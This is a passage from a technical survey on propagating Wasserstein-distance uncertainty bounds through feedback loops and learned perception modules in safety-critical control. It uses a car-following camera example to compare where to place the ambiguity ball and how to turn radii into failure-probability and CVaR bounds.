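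A joint ball can also make a stable system look unstable. For example, if a state follows x′ = 0.9x + w, where w is independent noise, the map from (x, w) to x′ has a Lipschitz constant of √(0.9² + 1²) ≈ 1.35, so the radius of the joint ball grows without limit under recursion. Treating the two inputs separately gives ε′ = 0.9ε + ε_w, which converges.

### When the radius settles in a loop

In a feedback loop, the output of one pass becomes the input of the next. If the map around the loop has constant a and each pass adds δ, the radius after n passes is

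εₙ = aⁿ · ε₀ + δ · (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a).

For a below 1, the loop is a contraction. The starting radius fades away, and the limit is δ/(1 − a). For a above 1, the same formula grows exponentially. At a = 1, the radius grows by δ per pass. With δ = 0.05 and a starting radius of zero:

| Loop constant a | Radius after 20 passes | Radius after 50 passes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
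| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.86 | 58 | none |

A constant bias reaches this limit. If the real system follows x′ = 0.9x + w + 0.05 and the model leaves out the 0.05, the two distributions have the same shape, and the gap between their means grows to 0.5. Rudolf and Schweizer likewise find that their bounds cannot be improved in general for autoregressive models like this one.

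A loop can settle even if its one-step Lipschitz constant is above 1. Suppose the state holds a position and a speed, and at each step the new position is half the old one plus twice the speed, while the speed halves. The constant for one step is 2.12, so the recursion with δ = 0.05 gives a radius of about 150,000 after 20 steps. But the constant for five steps is 0.63, because the speed has fallen almost to zero by then.

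Rudolf and Schweizer's proof uses these combined constants. It replaces the real system with the model one step at a time, so an error made at step i is multiplied by the combined constant of all the remaining steps, not the product of their separate constants. In this example, the combined constants for 0, 1, 2, … steps are 1, 2.12, 2.03, 1.51, 1.00, 0.63 and so on. They add up to about 9.2, so the radius never exceeds 0.46.

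Their main theorem also covers errors that grow with the state, for which no single δ exists. Suppose the error at a deviation of x metres is 0.01 × (1 + |x|). If the engineer can show that the average of 1 + |x| stays at or below 5 on the real system, the theorem applies with δ = 0.05, and the limit for a = 0.9 is again 0.5.

### Radii after 20 steps

Adams and colleagues apply the recursion to systems with independent noise at every step. Their Proposition 2 takes the radius of Theorem 5.1, which weights steep points by their probability, and adds the noise radius to it. Proposition 3 gives the limit for a contraction with constant L:

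ε_noise/(1 − L) + L·η/(1 − L),

where η bounds the error from replacing the centre with finitely many points at each step. This error has a factor of L because it arises before the map, while the noise arrives after it. With L = 0.9 and both errors at 0.05, the limit is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. More points can reduce η, but the first term stays as long as the noise distribution is uncertain.

The tests ran for 20 steps on several systems. The Double Spiral rotates a two-dimensional state by 22.5° and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8 at each step. Another system is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons that imitates a pendulum. The runs below used 100 points per step and match the entries for five mixture components elsewhere in the same table, not those for ten.

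| Starting W_2 radius | Noise radius per step | Double Spiral after 20 steps | Pendulum network after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.433 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.620 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.544 | 2.497 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.718 |

For the Double Spiral, a starting radius ten times as large changes the result by only 0.001, as expected for a contraction. Raising the noise radius from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.445 to the result. This is 4.94 times the increase in the noise radius, which matches the recursion for a = 0.8 over 20 steps.

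But the Double Spiral is not a contraction. It turns the state one way if the first coordinate is positive and the other way if it is negative, so its output jumps where that coordinate is zero. Two states just either side of (0, −0.5) end up 0.31 apart, however close they were before. Proposition 3 therefore doesn't apply, because it needs a global Lipschitz constant below 1 and this map has no finite Lipschitz constant.

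The published radii do not appear to include the effect of the jump. In the first step, a shift of W_2 size 0.01 can move about 6% of the starting distribution across the line. By a rough calculation, this shifts the output distribution by about 0.04, but multiplying 0.01 by a factor of 0.8 gives a radius of only 0.008. The true distributions may therefore lie outside the published balls.

For the pendulum network, the table implies a loop constant of about 1.004. Over 20 steps, this multiplies a change in the starting radius by 1.09 and a change in the noise radius by about 21. Adams and colleagues describe this accumulation of noise as exponential, but it is close to linear over those 20 steps. They attribute the growth to loose slope bounds for the network.

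About 0.40 of the 0.620 in the second row comes from approximating the centre rather than from the starting radius or the noise. More computation can reduce this part. With both radii at 0.001, using ten mixture components instead of five cut the pendulum's radius from 0.423 to 0.391, and using 1,000 points as well cut it to 0.355.

A limited output range can stop the growth even when a is above 1. Figueiredo and colleagues ran the mountain car, whose motion is bounded, for 50 steps. With the global Lipschitz constant, the W_2 radius roughly doubled at each step, reaching 99 after 10 steps and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ after 50. With Theorem 5.1, the radius was 3.0 after 10 steps and 3.2 after 50. The actual distance, estimated from samples, was about 0.07, so the bound from Theorem 5.1 was still nearly 50 times too large.

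Another option is to stop the growth by estimating the ball again. *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) plans a robot's route by multiplying radii along each candidate path, and relearns the ball from simulated runs at selected points.

### A camera inside the loop

Suppose a controller tries to keep the car 30 m behind the one ahead, and at each step corrects a tenth of the deviation that the network reports. If x is the true deviation from 30 m and e is the network's error, the next deviation is

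x − 0.1 · (x + e) = 0.9x − 0.1e.

In the running example, the average size of the error is at most 2.003 m. If this bound holds at every step, then a = 0.9 and δ = 0.2003, and the average deviation stays below 2.003 m. The error may depend on the deviation because δ bounds the average size of the error itself, not the distance between its distribution and a reference distribution.

The weak point is the condition that the error bound holds at every step. The bound requires the camera images to stay within 0.1 of the recorded ones, but the controller's own mistakes change the images. In the earlier sketch of a square car, a gap of 32 m instead of 30 m changes the image by 4.8 units, or 2.4 per metre. Unless the recordings already include such gaps in the right proportions, the images leave the ball where the guarantee holds.

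Using module constants to bound the feedback loop doesn't work either. A metre of extra gap changes the image by 2.4 units, which can change the estimate by up to 48 m and the correction by up to 4.8 m. The loop constant is then 1 + 4.8 = 5.8.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat the error as a function of the car's state rather than of the pixels. They assume that within a distance r of each training state, the error changes by at most S times the distance from that state. In the car-following loop, the constant a becomes 0.9 + 0.1S, so the loop contracts if S is below 1. With S = 0.5 and an error of at most 0.5 m at the target gap, a is 0.95 and δ is 0.05, and the deviation never exceeds 1 m. S can be smaller than the slope bound of 20 because it only has to hold for images that a change in the gap can produce, not for every possible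 image.

Their general result combines two inequalities. Let R₀ be the largest error on the training data, n the distance from the training states that the car would reach with perfect perception, and Φ the largest deviation that a perception error of size 1 can cause over time. Then

largest error ≤ R₀ + S · (largest deviation),
largest deviation ≤ n + Φ · (largest error).

If S·Φ is below 1, substituting one into the other gives

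largest error ≤ (S·n + R₀)/(1 − S·Φ).

The theorem as printed has n where it should have S·n, which makes the bound too small if S is above 1. The deviation must also stay below r, or the slope bound no longer applies. This condition limits how large Φ can be, and the engineer can include it when designing the controller.

For a class of systems, Dean and colleagues construct an error function with slope S that makes the loop unstable when the condition S·Φ < 1 fails. In the car-following loop, for example, a network that returns 30 m for every image has an error that changes by 1 m per metre of gap, so S = 1. The controller can't correct deviations because its input doesn't change when the gap does. This network has a Lipschitz constant of 0 with respect to the image, so a small L does not guarantee a stable loop.

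The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be linear and known, and the image must be a fixed function of the state, so the main analysis doesn't cover weather or glare. Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to noise if its effect on the network's output is bounded. The engineer must also estimate S from samples around every training state and add a margin for the gaps between samples. A grid with ten steps per radius needs about 100 samples per training state for a two-dimensional state and about a million for a six-dimensional one.

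The tests used images of a moving white circle and the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 runs per setting. Controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed. One perception method, which matches visual features, may break the smoothness assumption, so its success is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

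Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, use the same recursion with sets of states instead of distributions. They bound the estimation error by η for all images within a fixed distance of the current one, then compute the states the system can reach:

next set = (A + BK) · current set + all errors −BK·e with |e| ≤ η + all disturbances.

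Here A and B describe the system and K is the controller's gain. This covers any dependence between the error and the state, because it allows the worst error at every step. But it assumes the network is exactly right on an unaltered image. Wang and colleagues say the method extends easily if the network's own inaccuracy has a known bound, but that such a bound is very hard to derive.

They also did not run the whole loop. They bounded the errors of a small network that tells odd digits from even ones and separately verified a control system with an assumed error bound. For one version of the network, whose output ranged from −0.09 to 1.19, the error bounds averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.29.

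The Wasserstein recursion can account for the rare faults that Dean and colleagues leave out. Suppose glare affects at most one frame in a thousand and makes the estimate wrong by up to 100 m. The average error then rises by at most 0.1 m, so δ in the car-following loop rises from 0.05 to 0.06, and the limit on the average deviation rises from 1 m to 1.2 m. But a single bad frame can change the gap by 10 m, so the slope bound S = 0.5 has to hold at least that far from the target. If the engineer has checked it only within 4 m, the 1.2 m limit is not valid.

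## Setting the radius at the pixels or at a module's output

Nothing so far justifies the input radius of 0.1 in the running example. A real engineer has to choose a radius that covers two things. The recorded images are only a sample, so they differ from the distribution that produced them even if conditions never change. Conditions also do change after launch. Let P be the distribution during recording, P_N the N recorded samples and Q the distribution in use. By the triangle inequality,

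W_p(P_N, Q) ≤ W_p(P_N, P) + W_p(P, Q).

The first term is sampling error and the second is real shift. Kuhn and colleagues describe a radius that falls to zero as data accumulate, which is right only for the first term. Collecting more images of dry roads, for example, does not reduce the shift from dry roads to rainy ones. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses a single radius for both terms, and its protection holds only if the test distribution lies inside the ball, which can't be determined by collecting more data.

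### How fast sampling error falls

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between N independent samples and the distribution they came from. If that distribution has a finite moment of some order above 2, the W_1 distance falls at least as fast as

- N^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- N^(−1/2) · log(1 + N) in two,
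- N^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions.

The last rate is slow because samples leave gaps. If we divide a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes with sides of about N^(−1/d) and draw N points uniformly, a fixed share of the small cubes will usually be empty. The mass in them has to travel roughly one side length to reach a sample.

Halving the error takes four times the data for a single number, but about 2^d times the data in d dimensions, or 1,024 times for d = 10. For an image with a million pixels, a billion samples reduce the factor N^(−1/d) only to 0.99998.

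Real images don't fill pixel space, so the effective dimension can be much smaller. If six quantities, such as distance and lighting, determined every image through a Lipschitz map, the Lipschitz rule would carry their sampling error over to the images, and halving it would take 64 times the data. (If the input consists of independent parts, the structured sets of Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also reduce the dimension, but neighbouring pixels are not independent.)

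This argument fails when the images contain sensor noise, because the noise is independent in every pixel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, two photographs of the same scene are √2 × 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 14 apart, so the sampling error is about 14 even if the recordings include every possible scene. A ball of radius 0.1 around the recorded images therefore doesn't contain the distribution that produced them. With the slope bound of 20, a radius of 14 gives an output radius of 283 m, which is more than the range of the estimate.

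### A radius for a single number

Sampling error is much easier to handle for the scalar error f(x) − y, which lies between −100 m and 100 m. For scalars, W_1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 10,000 independent samples give an empirical distribution function within 0.0136 of the true one everywhere, with 95% confidence, so the radius is at most 0.0136 × 200 = 2.7 m.

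This ignores that almost all the recorded errors are 0. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses how little the recorded errors vary, and it limits the true average size of the error to 0.092 m with the same confidence. Moving every recorded error to 0 and then moving to the true distribution takes an average move of at most 0.003 + 0.092 = 0.095 m. Nearly all of this distance allows for rare errors of up to 100 m that the sample may have missed.

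The bootstrap gives a much smaller radius, but it is not safe here. It draws new sample sets from the recorded samples and measures each set's distance from the original. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) uses the 90th percentile of these distances as the radius for a one-dimensional disturbance, and describes the result as a simulation calibration. With ten errors of 3 m among 10,000 frames, the bootstrap gives a radius of about 1.5 mm. If one frame in 10,000 really has an error of 100 m, there is a 37% chance that the recordings contain no such frame. The true distribution is then about 10 mm from the recorded one, outside the bootstrap radius.

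The order p also affects the rate. Fournier and Guillin's bound applies to the average p-th power of the distance, so W_2 for a single number can fall as slowly as N^(−1/4), in which case halving it takes 16 times the data. W_∞ may not fall at all, because if the recorded share of 3 m errors differs even slightly from the true share, some mass has to move 3 m.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a W_∞ radius that does shrink as the number of samples N grows, assuming the density is at least m everywhere in the range. With confidence 1 − β, the radius is (1/m) · √(ln(2/β)/(2N)). Over a range of 200 metres, m cannot exceed 1/200, so 10,000 frames give a radius of 2.7 metres at best, and a far larger one if most errors are near 0. They add that engineers rarely know the constants in such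 formulas, so engineers tune the radius instead and lose the guarantee.

If conditions stay the same, the engineer may not need a ball. In that case, Long and colleagues recommend defaulting to conformal prediction, which sets a limit from the ranks of recorded errors. For example, the engineer can use the largest of 2,995 independent errors as the limit. With 95% confidence, new errors will exceed it in at most one in a thousand frames, because the chance that all 2,995 fall below the true one-in-a-thousand level is 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 5%.

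### What pixel distance measures

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the image by √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52 in L2 distance. That is fifteen times the radius of 0.1, although the scene is unchanged. In the running example's larger images, the same brightening moves the image by 3.9. A radius of 0.1 allows a one-step change in only 650 of their million pixels.

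Changes that matter to the planner can be much smaller. The table compares four changes to a million-pixel image. The third row assumes that neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, and the last uses the earlier sketch of a square car.

| Change to every image | Pixel distance | Change in true distance | Output radius with a slope bound of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step brighter in every pixel | 3.9 | none | 78 m |
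| A second photograph with sensor noise of 0.01 | 14 | none | 100 m (the full range) |
| Camera image shifted sideways by one pixel | 50 | none | 100 m (the full range) |
| Car at 100 m instead of 90 m | 2.0 | 10 m | 40 m |

Any pixel ball large enough to include a slight, harmless brightening also includes dangerous distributions in which distant cars look 10 m closer or further away than they are.

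Preprocessing can remove some harmless changes. If the software subtracts each image's average brightness before the network runs, and the engineer places the ball after that step, uniformly brightening an image moves it a distance of zero. The same idea applies to a ball placed deeper in the network.

### Features or output error

Suppose the engineer splits the network into a first part g, which turns the image into 64 features, and a second part h, which turns the features into a distance. A ball placed at the output of g contains distributions of pairs (g(x), y). Passing it through h multiplies its radius only by the slope bound of h, or by 1 if that is larger. This helps if training has made g insensitive to brightness and noise.

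The feature radius, however, is meaningful only relative to the scale of the features. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing h's input weights by 10 makes every feature distance ten times as large without changing the network's answers. An engineer also can't judge by inspection how far fog moves the features. Unlabelled images from foggy roads can show how g(x) shifts, but, as in the earlier example of two images with exchanged distances, only pairs with known true distances can bound the error. Halving the sampling error in 64 dimensions can also take 2⁶⁴ times the data.

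At the output, the engineer puts the ball around the distribution of errors. Suppose a car with an accurate distance sensor records 10,000 independent frames in rain, of which 1% have an error of 3 m and the rest have none. The empirical Bernstein inequality bounds the true mean absolute error in rain by 0.124 m. The error distribution in rain is therefore within 0.127 m of the dry centre, compared with 2 m for the pixel ball. Any mix of dry and rainy driving also stays within this radius, so the engineer doesn't need to know how often it will rain. This guarantee has 90% confidence because the bounds for dry and rainy roads both have to hold.

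Independence is hard to satisfy because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the 10,000 frames come from 100 drives and each drive gives almost the same error throughout, the engineer effectively has 100 samples, and the radius rises to almost 9 m. Fournier and Guillin extend their rates to some sequences whose dependence fades over time, but this doesn't give a usable number for a particular set of drives.

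| Place of the ball | Radius multiplied by | Data needed to halve the sampling error | What the ball supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and true distance | 20 | about 2^1,000,000 times as much | a limit on the error for every shift up to the radius, seen or unseen |
| 64 features and true distance | slope bound of h, or 1 if larger | up to about 2⁶⁴ times as much | the same, for shifts measured by this network's features |
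| Error | 1 | about 4 times as much | a limit, with a stated confidence, for the recorded conditions and their mixes |

The pixel ball bounds the error whatever caused the shift, as long as the images and distances in use lie within the radius. This includes snow that nobody has recorded, but only if the snow moves the images by no more than 0.1 on average, and it almost certainly moves them much further. The output ball supports a statistical claim about the rain the test car drove through. The claim might also hold in snow, but the engineer can't know without driving in it. If anyone retrains the network, the engineer has to recompute the errors on all the recordings.

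Aolaritei and colleagues, in their paper on conformal prediction, propagate the ball in the same way. They define it on the inputs with two numbers, a distance ε that every input may move and a share ρ of inputs that may move anywhere. After a map with Lipschitz constant k, the numbers become kε and ρ. The paper then drops k and sets both numbers directly for the output scores.

Their two numbers also suit the pixel ball, because an engineer can estimate how often glare occurs separately from the size of the small changes to every image. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the local constant of 8 is enough for the small changes, since they all stay within the region where it holds. The output then has ε = 0.8 m, and ρ is still 0.001.

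### How recent work sets the radius

Measuring a ball at a module's output also restarts the recursion along a pipeline, so the radii of earlier modules no longer matter. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) measures balls from data at a few time steps and propagates them between those steps. Most recent methods for learned components also work with outputs, but differ in where they get information about the shift.

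In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study a planner that has to avoid other moving agents. They put the ball around the distribution of errors in predicting those agents' paths. They write that the size of the shift can't be known without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few trajectories in deployment. If a condition has no data, they pool data from the most similar conditions. This is reasonable for slightly denser traffic, but it doesn't bound the error in conditions unlike those they have data for.

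The planner was tested in ten simulated environments with steadily larger shifts. A generative model was trained on every second environment, so four of the five unseen ones lay between two it had seen. Both robust versions of the planner kept the intended 90% coverage in all ten. One version used a theoretical upper bound on W_2 as the radius of a W_∞ ball. A bound on W_2 does not bound W_∞, so this version's coverage is an experimental result rather than a guarantee unless something else bounds W_∞.

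*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the W_1 distance between calibration and test scores to limit how much coverage a predictor can lose.

Simulators are a second source for the radius. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds the W_1 gap between simulated and real dynamics by the spread among simulated outcomes, plus a correction for how far reality may differ from the simulator's average. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) compares robot data with simulated data separately for each measured quantity and averages the distances. This average is useful for tuning a simulator but not for setting a radius, because every distance can be zero even if two joints always move together in simulation and always in opposite directions on the robot.

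An engineer without either source has to rely on judgement. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets the radius, and a separate weight for each input feature, based on estimates of how likely each feature is to shift. This is practical for a table with columns such as age and income. Nobody can make these estimates for a million pixels, but an engineer might be able to for a few scene properties.

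In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) trains one model to choose the centre of a Wasserstein ball and another to choose its radius, then corrects the radius with conformal prediction on past problems. The correction assumes that new problems resemble the past ones. In experiments that included shifted distributions, Guo found that learned and calibrated balls can be more reliable, but do not automatically have a smaller radius or lead to better decisions.

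Work on vision-based control usually calibrates a plain error bound instead of a Wasserstein ball. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reached 100% safety in a small-scale driving test, where an earlier method had reported 93%, but its guarantee holds only if the learned error bound is valid. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* considers a cruise-control system much like the running example, in which rain and fog increase the error in the distance to the car ahead. It learns its perception contract from data with a Bayesian neural network, so the contract also depends on which weather the data include.

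## From an output ball to a probability of failure

The planner's engineer wants to know how often the error is unsafe, meaning 6 m or more, and a ball around the error distribution doesn't give that probability directly. In the running example, the distribution at the centre of the ball has 99.9% of errors at 0 m and 0.1% at 3 m, so none are unsafe. Other distributions in the ball can put probability mass at 6 m or beyond, and the radius limits how much.

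### The margin inequality

Let A be the set of unsafe errors, P the centre and Q any distribution with W_p(P, Q) ≤ R. For every margin r above zero,

Q(A) ≤ P(errors closer than r to A) + (R/r)ᵖ.

To prove the bound, we use an optimal coupling to match each error drawn from Q with one drawn from P. If the error from Q is unsafe, then either its partner lies closer than r to A, or the two errors are at least r apart. The probability of the first case is at most the centre's probability of an error closer than r to A. The probability of the second is at most (R/r)ᵖ by Markov's inequality, because the average p-th power of the distance is at most Rᵖ.

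The engineer can choose r freely. With a W_1 radius of 0.3 m, r = 3 m gives a bound of 0 + 0.3/3 = 10%, since no centre error is closer than 3 m to the unsafe set. With r = 6 m, the 3 m errors count too, and the bound is 0.1% + 0.3/6 = 5.1%. With any larger r, the 0 m errors count as well, and the bound becomes useless.

### The exact worst case

The inequality treats an error of 3 m as if it were already unsafe, although moving it to 6 m uses up part of the radius. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give the exact worst case. In the notation used here, it is the smallest value over r of

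(R/r)ᵖ + average over the centre of max(0, 1 − (distance to A / r)ᵖ).

This is the margin inequality with a partial count. For p = 1 and r = 6, an error of 3 m counts as 1 − 3/6 = ½ instead of 1. For a radius of 0.3 m, the worst-case probability of failure is therefore 5% + 0.05% = 5.05%.

A worst-case distribution moves the mass nearest to the unsafe set first. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as greedy transport, which takes each sample either to the nearest point of the boundary or nowhere, and splits at most one sample. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, write it as a procedure for N samples:

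1. Compute each sample's distance to the unsafe set and sort the samples by it.
2. Multiply the radius by N to get the total distance available.
3. Move samples to the unsafe set in order until the next one costs more than what is left.
4. Move the fraction of that sample that the remainder pays for.

With 1,000 samples and a radius of 0.3 m, the errors can move a total of 300 m. Moving the single 3 m error into the unsafe region takes 3 m. The remaining 297 m can move 49.5 of the errors at 0 m by 6 m each, so 50.5 of the 1,000 samples end up unsafe.

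Blanchet and Murthy show that if the centre has no point masses, the worst-case probability equals the centre's probability of a slightly larger set. Suppose the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 6 m and the W_1 radius were 0.03 m. Moving all errors above 5.4 m up to 6 m would use the whole radius, so the worst-case probability is the centre's probability of an error above 5.4 m, which is 10%. The margin inequality gives a bound of 14% at its best r.

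With a well-chosen r, the bound is at most twice the worst-case probability. Let u be the furthest distance that the worst case moves any mass. The worst case moves all mass closer than u, so the first term at r = u is at most the worst-case probability. It moves no mass further than u, so Rᵖ is at most uᵖ times that probability, and the second term at r = u is at most the worst-case probability too.

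### What each radius allows

In the running example, the exact worst case for W_1 radii between 0.003 m and 5.997 m is (R + 0.003)/6. Earlier sections worked out these radii for an input ball of radius 0.1:

| Where the radius comes from | W_1 radius of the error ball | Largest probability of an unsafe error |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, 1,000 | 100 m | 100% |
| True global constant, 50 | 5 m | 83.4% |
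| Local constant and output range, 20 | 2 m | 33.4% |
| Lowest constant of an accurate network in the square-car sketch, 6.9 | 0.69 m | 11.6% |
| Slope bounds weighted by probability | 0.3 m | 5.05% |
| Errors measured in rain | 0.127 m | 2.2% |
| Constant of 1, the lowest that the transport cost permits | 0.1 m | 1.7% |

None of these would satisfy a safety engineer. Suppose the planner's proof tolerates an unsafe error in 0.2% of frames. Moving the 0.1% of the mass at 3 m to 6 m takes a Wasserstein distance of 0.003 m, and moving another 0.1% from 0 m to 6 m takes 0.006 m. The output radius can therefore be at most 0.009 m. With an input radius of 0.1, the overall Lipschitz constant can be at most 0.09.

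No network can achieve that with this transport cost, which keeps the constant at 1 or more. The engineer could raise the weight on true distance to about 11, but the network would still need a slope of at most 0.09, which is too small to tell near cars from far ones. Shrinking the input ball doesn't help either, because with a slope bound of 20 its radius would have to be 0.00045, less than one brightness step in a single pixel.

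The rain figure is poor for a different reason. Turning the recordings into a ball and the ball back into a probability makes the figure about 70 times larger than the bound from counting errors directly. The recordings contained 10,000 independent rainy frames with no unsafe error, so counting, as with the 2,995 errors earlier, puts the rate in rain below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The ball is useful when a later module needs the whole distribution of errors, or when conditions may drift beyond those recorded.

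### What the stronger balls assume

The same radius of 0.3 m gives very different answers for other orders p. Under W_2, the average squared distance moved can be at most 0.09 m². Moving the 3 m errors uses 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, and the remaining 0.081 can move 0.081/36 = 0.225% of the mass by 6 m, so about 0.33% of the mass can become unsafe. Under W_∞, no error can move more than 0.3 m, so none becomes unsafe.

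| | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability of an unsafe error at radius 0.3 m | 5.05% | 0.33% | 0 |
| Largest error radius that keeps it at or below 0.2% | 0.009 m | 0.21 m | just under 6 m |
| Largest overall constant, for an input radius of 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.1 | just under 60 |

A wider safety margin also helps proportionally more under W_2. If the planner could tolerate errors up to 12 m, the 5.05% would fall to 2.5% and the 0.33% to 0.11%.

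At an input radius of 0.1, a W_1 ball allows the earlier bad exposure setting in at most one frame in a thousand, a W_2 ball in at most one in a million, and a W_∞ ball in none. The zero in the table therefore holds only if the camera never has a fault, even for a single frame.

The 0.33% figure also requires a W_2 radius of 0.3 m at the output, but for the network in the running example, the same slope bounds gave a W_2 radius of about 2 m.

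A Kullback–Leibler ball would also give a failure probability of zero, but with less justification, because its centre puts no probability on unsafe errors and so no distribution in the ball can, however large the radius.

### Measuring the distance to failure at the input

An output ball has to cover every change in the error, including changes from 50 m to 100 m, but a failure probability depends only on whether the error reaches 6 m. Blanchet and Murthy's formula holds on almost any space, so the engineer can also apply it directly to the pairs of image and true distance. For each recorded pair, the formula then uses the size of the smallest input change that makes the error unsafe.

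A slope bound again gives a safe lower limit on that move without an adversarial search. A recorded pair with error e and slope bound s (at least 1) needs an input move of at least (6 − e)/s. This reproduces the figures in the table when every image has the same slope bound and improves on them otherwise.

- With a local constant of 8 within distance 5, an error of 0 m can become unsafe only after a move of 6/8 = 0.75, or after a move out of the region, which is longer still. The worst case is 13.4%, where the 2 m ball gave 33.4%. The output range of 100 m no longer matters.
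- With a slope bound of 2 for 99.9% of the images and 20 for the rest, the worst case is about 3.5%, where the 0.3 m ball gave 5.05%.
- With the same slope bounds and a W_2 input ball of radius 0.1, it is at most 0.29%. Going through the 2 m W_2 error ball would have given 11%.

The disadvantage is that the answer covers only one event. If the planner's limit changes from 6 m to 4 m, the engineer has to recompute it. The calculation also doesn't produce a ball to pass to the next module, so it suits the last stage of a pipeline, where the unsafe set is known.

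### Average costs and conditional value-at-risk

Safety cases that limit an average quantity, such as expected brake wear, need less work. If the quantity changes by at most K per metre of error, its average under any distribution in a W_1 ball of radius R differs from its average at the centre by at most K·R. With K = 0.5 and the 2 m ball, the average rises by at most 1.

A failure probability is the average of a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at 6 m, so it has no finite K. But a ramp that rises steadily from 0 at an error of 0 m to 1 at 6 m, then stays at 1, is never below that cost, so its average is an upper bound on the failure probability. The ramp's average at the centre is 0.001 × ½ = 0.05%. Its slope is 1/6, so the ball adds at most 0.3/6 = 5%, which gives 5.05% again.

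*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* shows that if a cost grows faster than the transport cost and errors have no upper limit, its worst-case average is infinite. In the running example errors stop at 100 m, so the average squared error stays finite, but within a W_1 radius of 0.3 m it can still rise from 0.009 to about 30 square metres.

Engineers who design a planner, rather than check a finished one, usually replace the failure probability with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level γ, this is the average of the worst γ share of errors:

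CVaR = the smallest value over τ of τ + (average of max(error − τ, 0))/γ.

The CVaR at level γ is the average of the worst γ share of errors. If it is below 6 m, less than a share γ of the errors can be 6 m or more, because otherwise the worst γ share would average at least 6 m. Over a W_1 ball of radius R, the CVaR exceeds the centre's by at most R/γ. In the running example, with R = 0.3 m and γ = 5.05%, the centre's CVaR is 0.003/0.0505 ≈ 0.06 m and the ball adds up to 0.3/0.0505 ≈ 5.94 m. The sum is 6 m, so the CVaR test gives the same 5.05% as the exact calculation.

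They agree because no recorded error is unsafe. Unlike a probability, CVaR also depends on how far an error goes past the limit. If the 0.1% of bad errors were 100 m instead of 3 m, the exact worst case would be 5.1%, but the smallest level that passes the CVaR test would be 6.7%. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) gives an exact condition with almost the same form as the CVaR test.

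Designers accept the difference because CVaR is easier to compute with. An exact limit on the failure probability lets the solver choose which samples may fail, so Chen and colleagues' exact version is a mixed-integer program. CVaR gives a convex constraint when the loss is convex in the design. Chen and colleagues show that CVaR is a tight convex approximation, but that the designs it produces can be severely worse than the exact ones. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, 2022) also describes CVaR as tight and compares it with two other approximations.

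One of those is Bonferroni's inequality, which handles several safety conditions by bounding each one separately and adding the results. Suppose that underestimating the distance by 20 m or more is also unsafe, because the car would brake hard for no reason. A W_1 radius of 0.3 m allows 5.05% for the overestimates and 0.3/20 = 1.5% for the underestimates, a total of 6.55%. This total is too high because each bound assumes that the full 0.3 m is available for its own condition. The worst-case probability of violating either condition is still 5.05%, since moving mass to +6 m uses less of the 0.3 m than moving it to −20 m.

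The alternative is to take the largest violation over all the conditions and limit its CVaR, which then depends on the units of each condition. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Programming with Wasserstein Metric* (2021) first multiplies each violation by a positive weight. The weights don't change the true probability of a violation, because a positive violation stays positive, but they do change the CVaR, and poorly chosen weights make the design more cautious than necessary.

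Aolaritei and colleagues also used a CVaR limit, again with five recorded noise sequences, to find a region that should contain a linear system's state after ten steps with 95% probability. The region missed many new trajectories when the ambiguity set's radius was small, but covered them well when the radius was larger.

### Modules that jump

Like the braking rule, other discrete decisions have no Lipschitz constant. The margin inequality works here because it needs only distances at the input of the decision. A decision changes between two matched inputs only if the move between them crosses the boundary. For a ball of radius R at the decision's input, the share of decisions that change is therefore at most

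P(inputs closer than r to a boundary) + (R/r)ᵖ,

and the greedy calculation gives the exact largest share.

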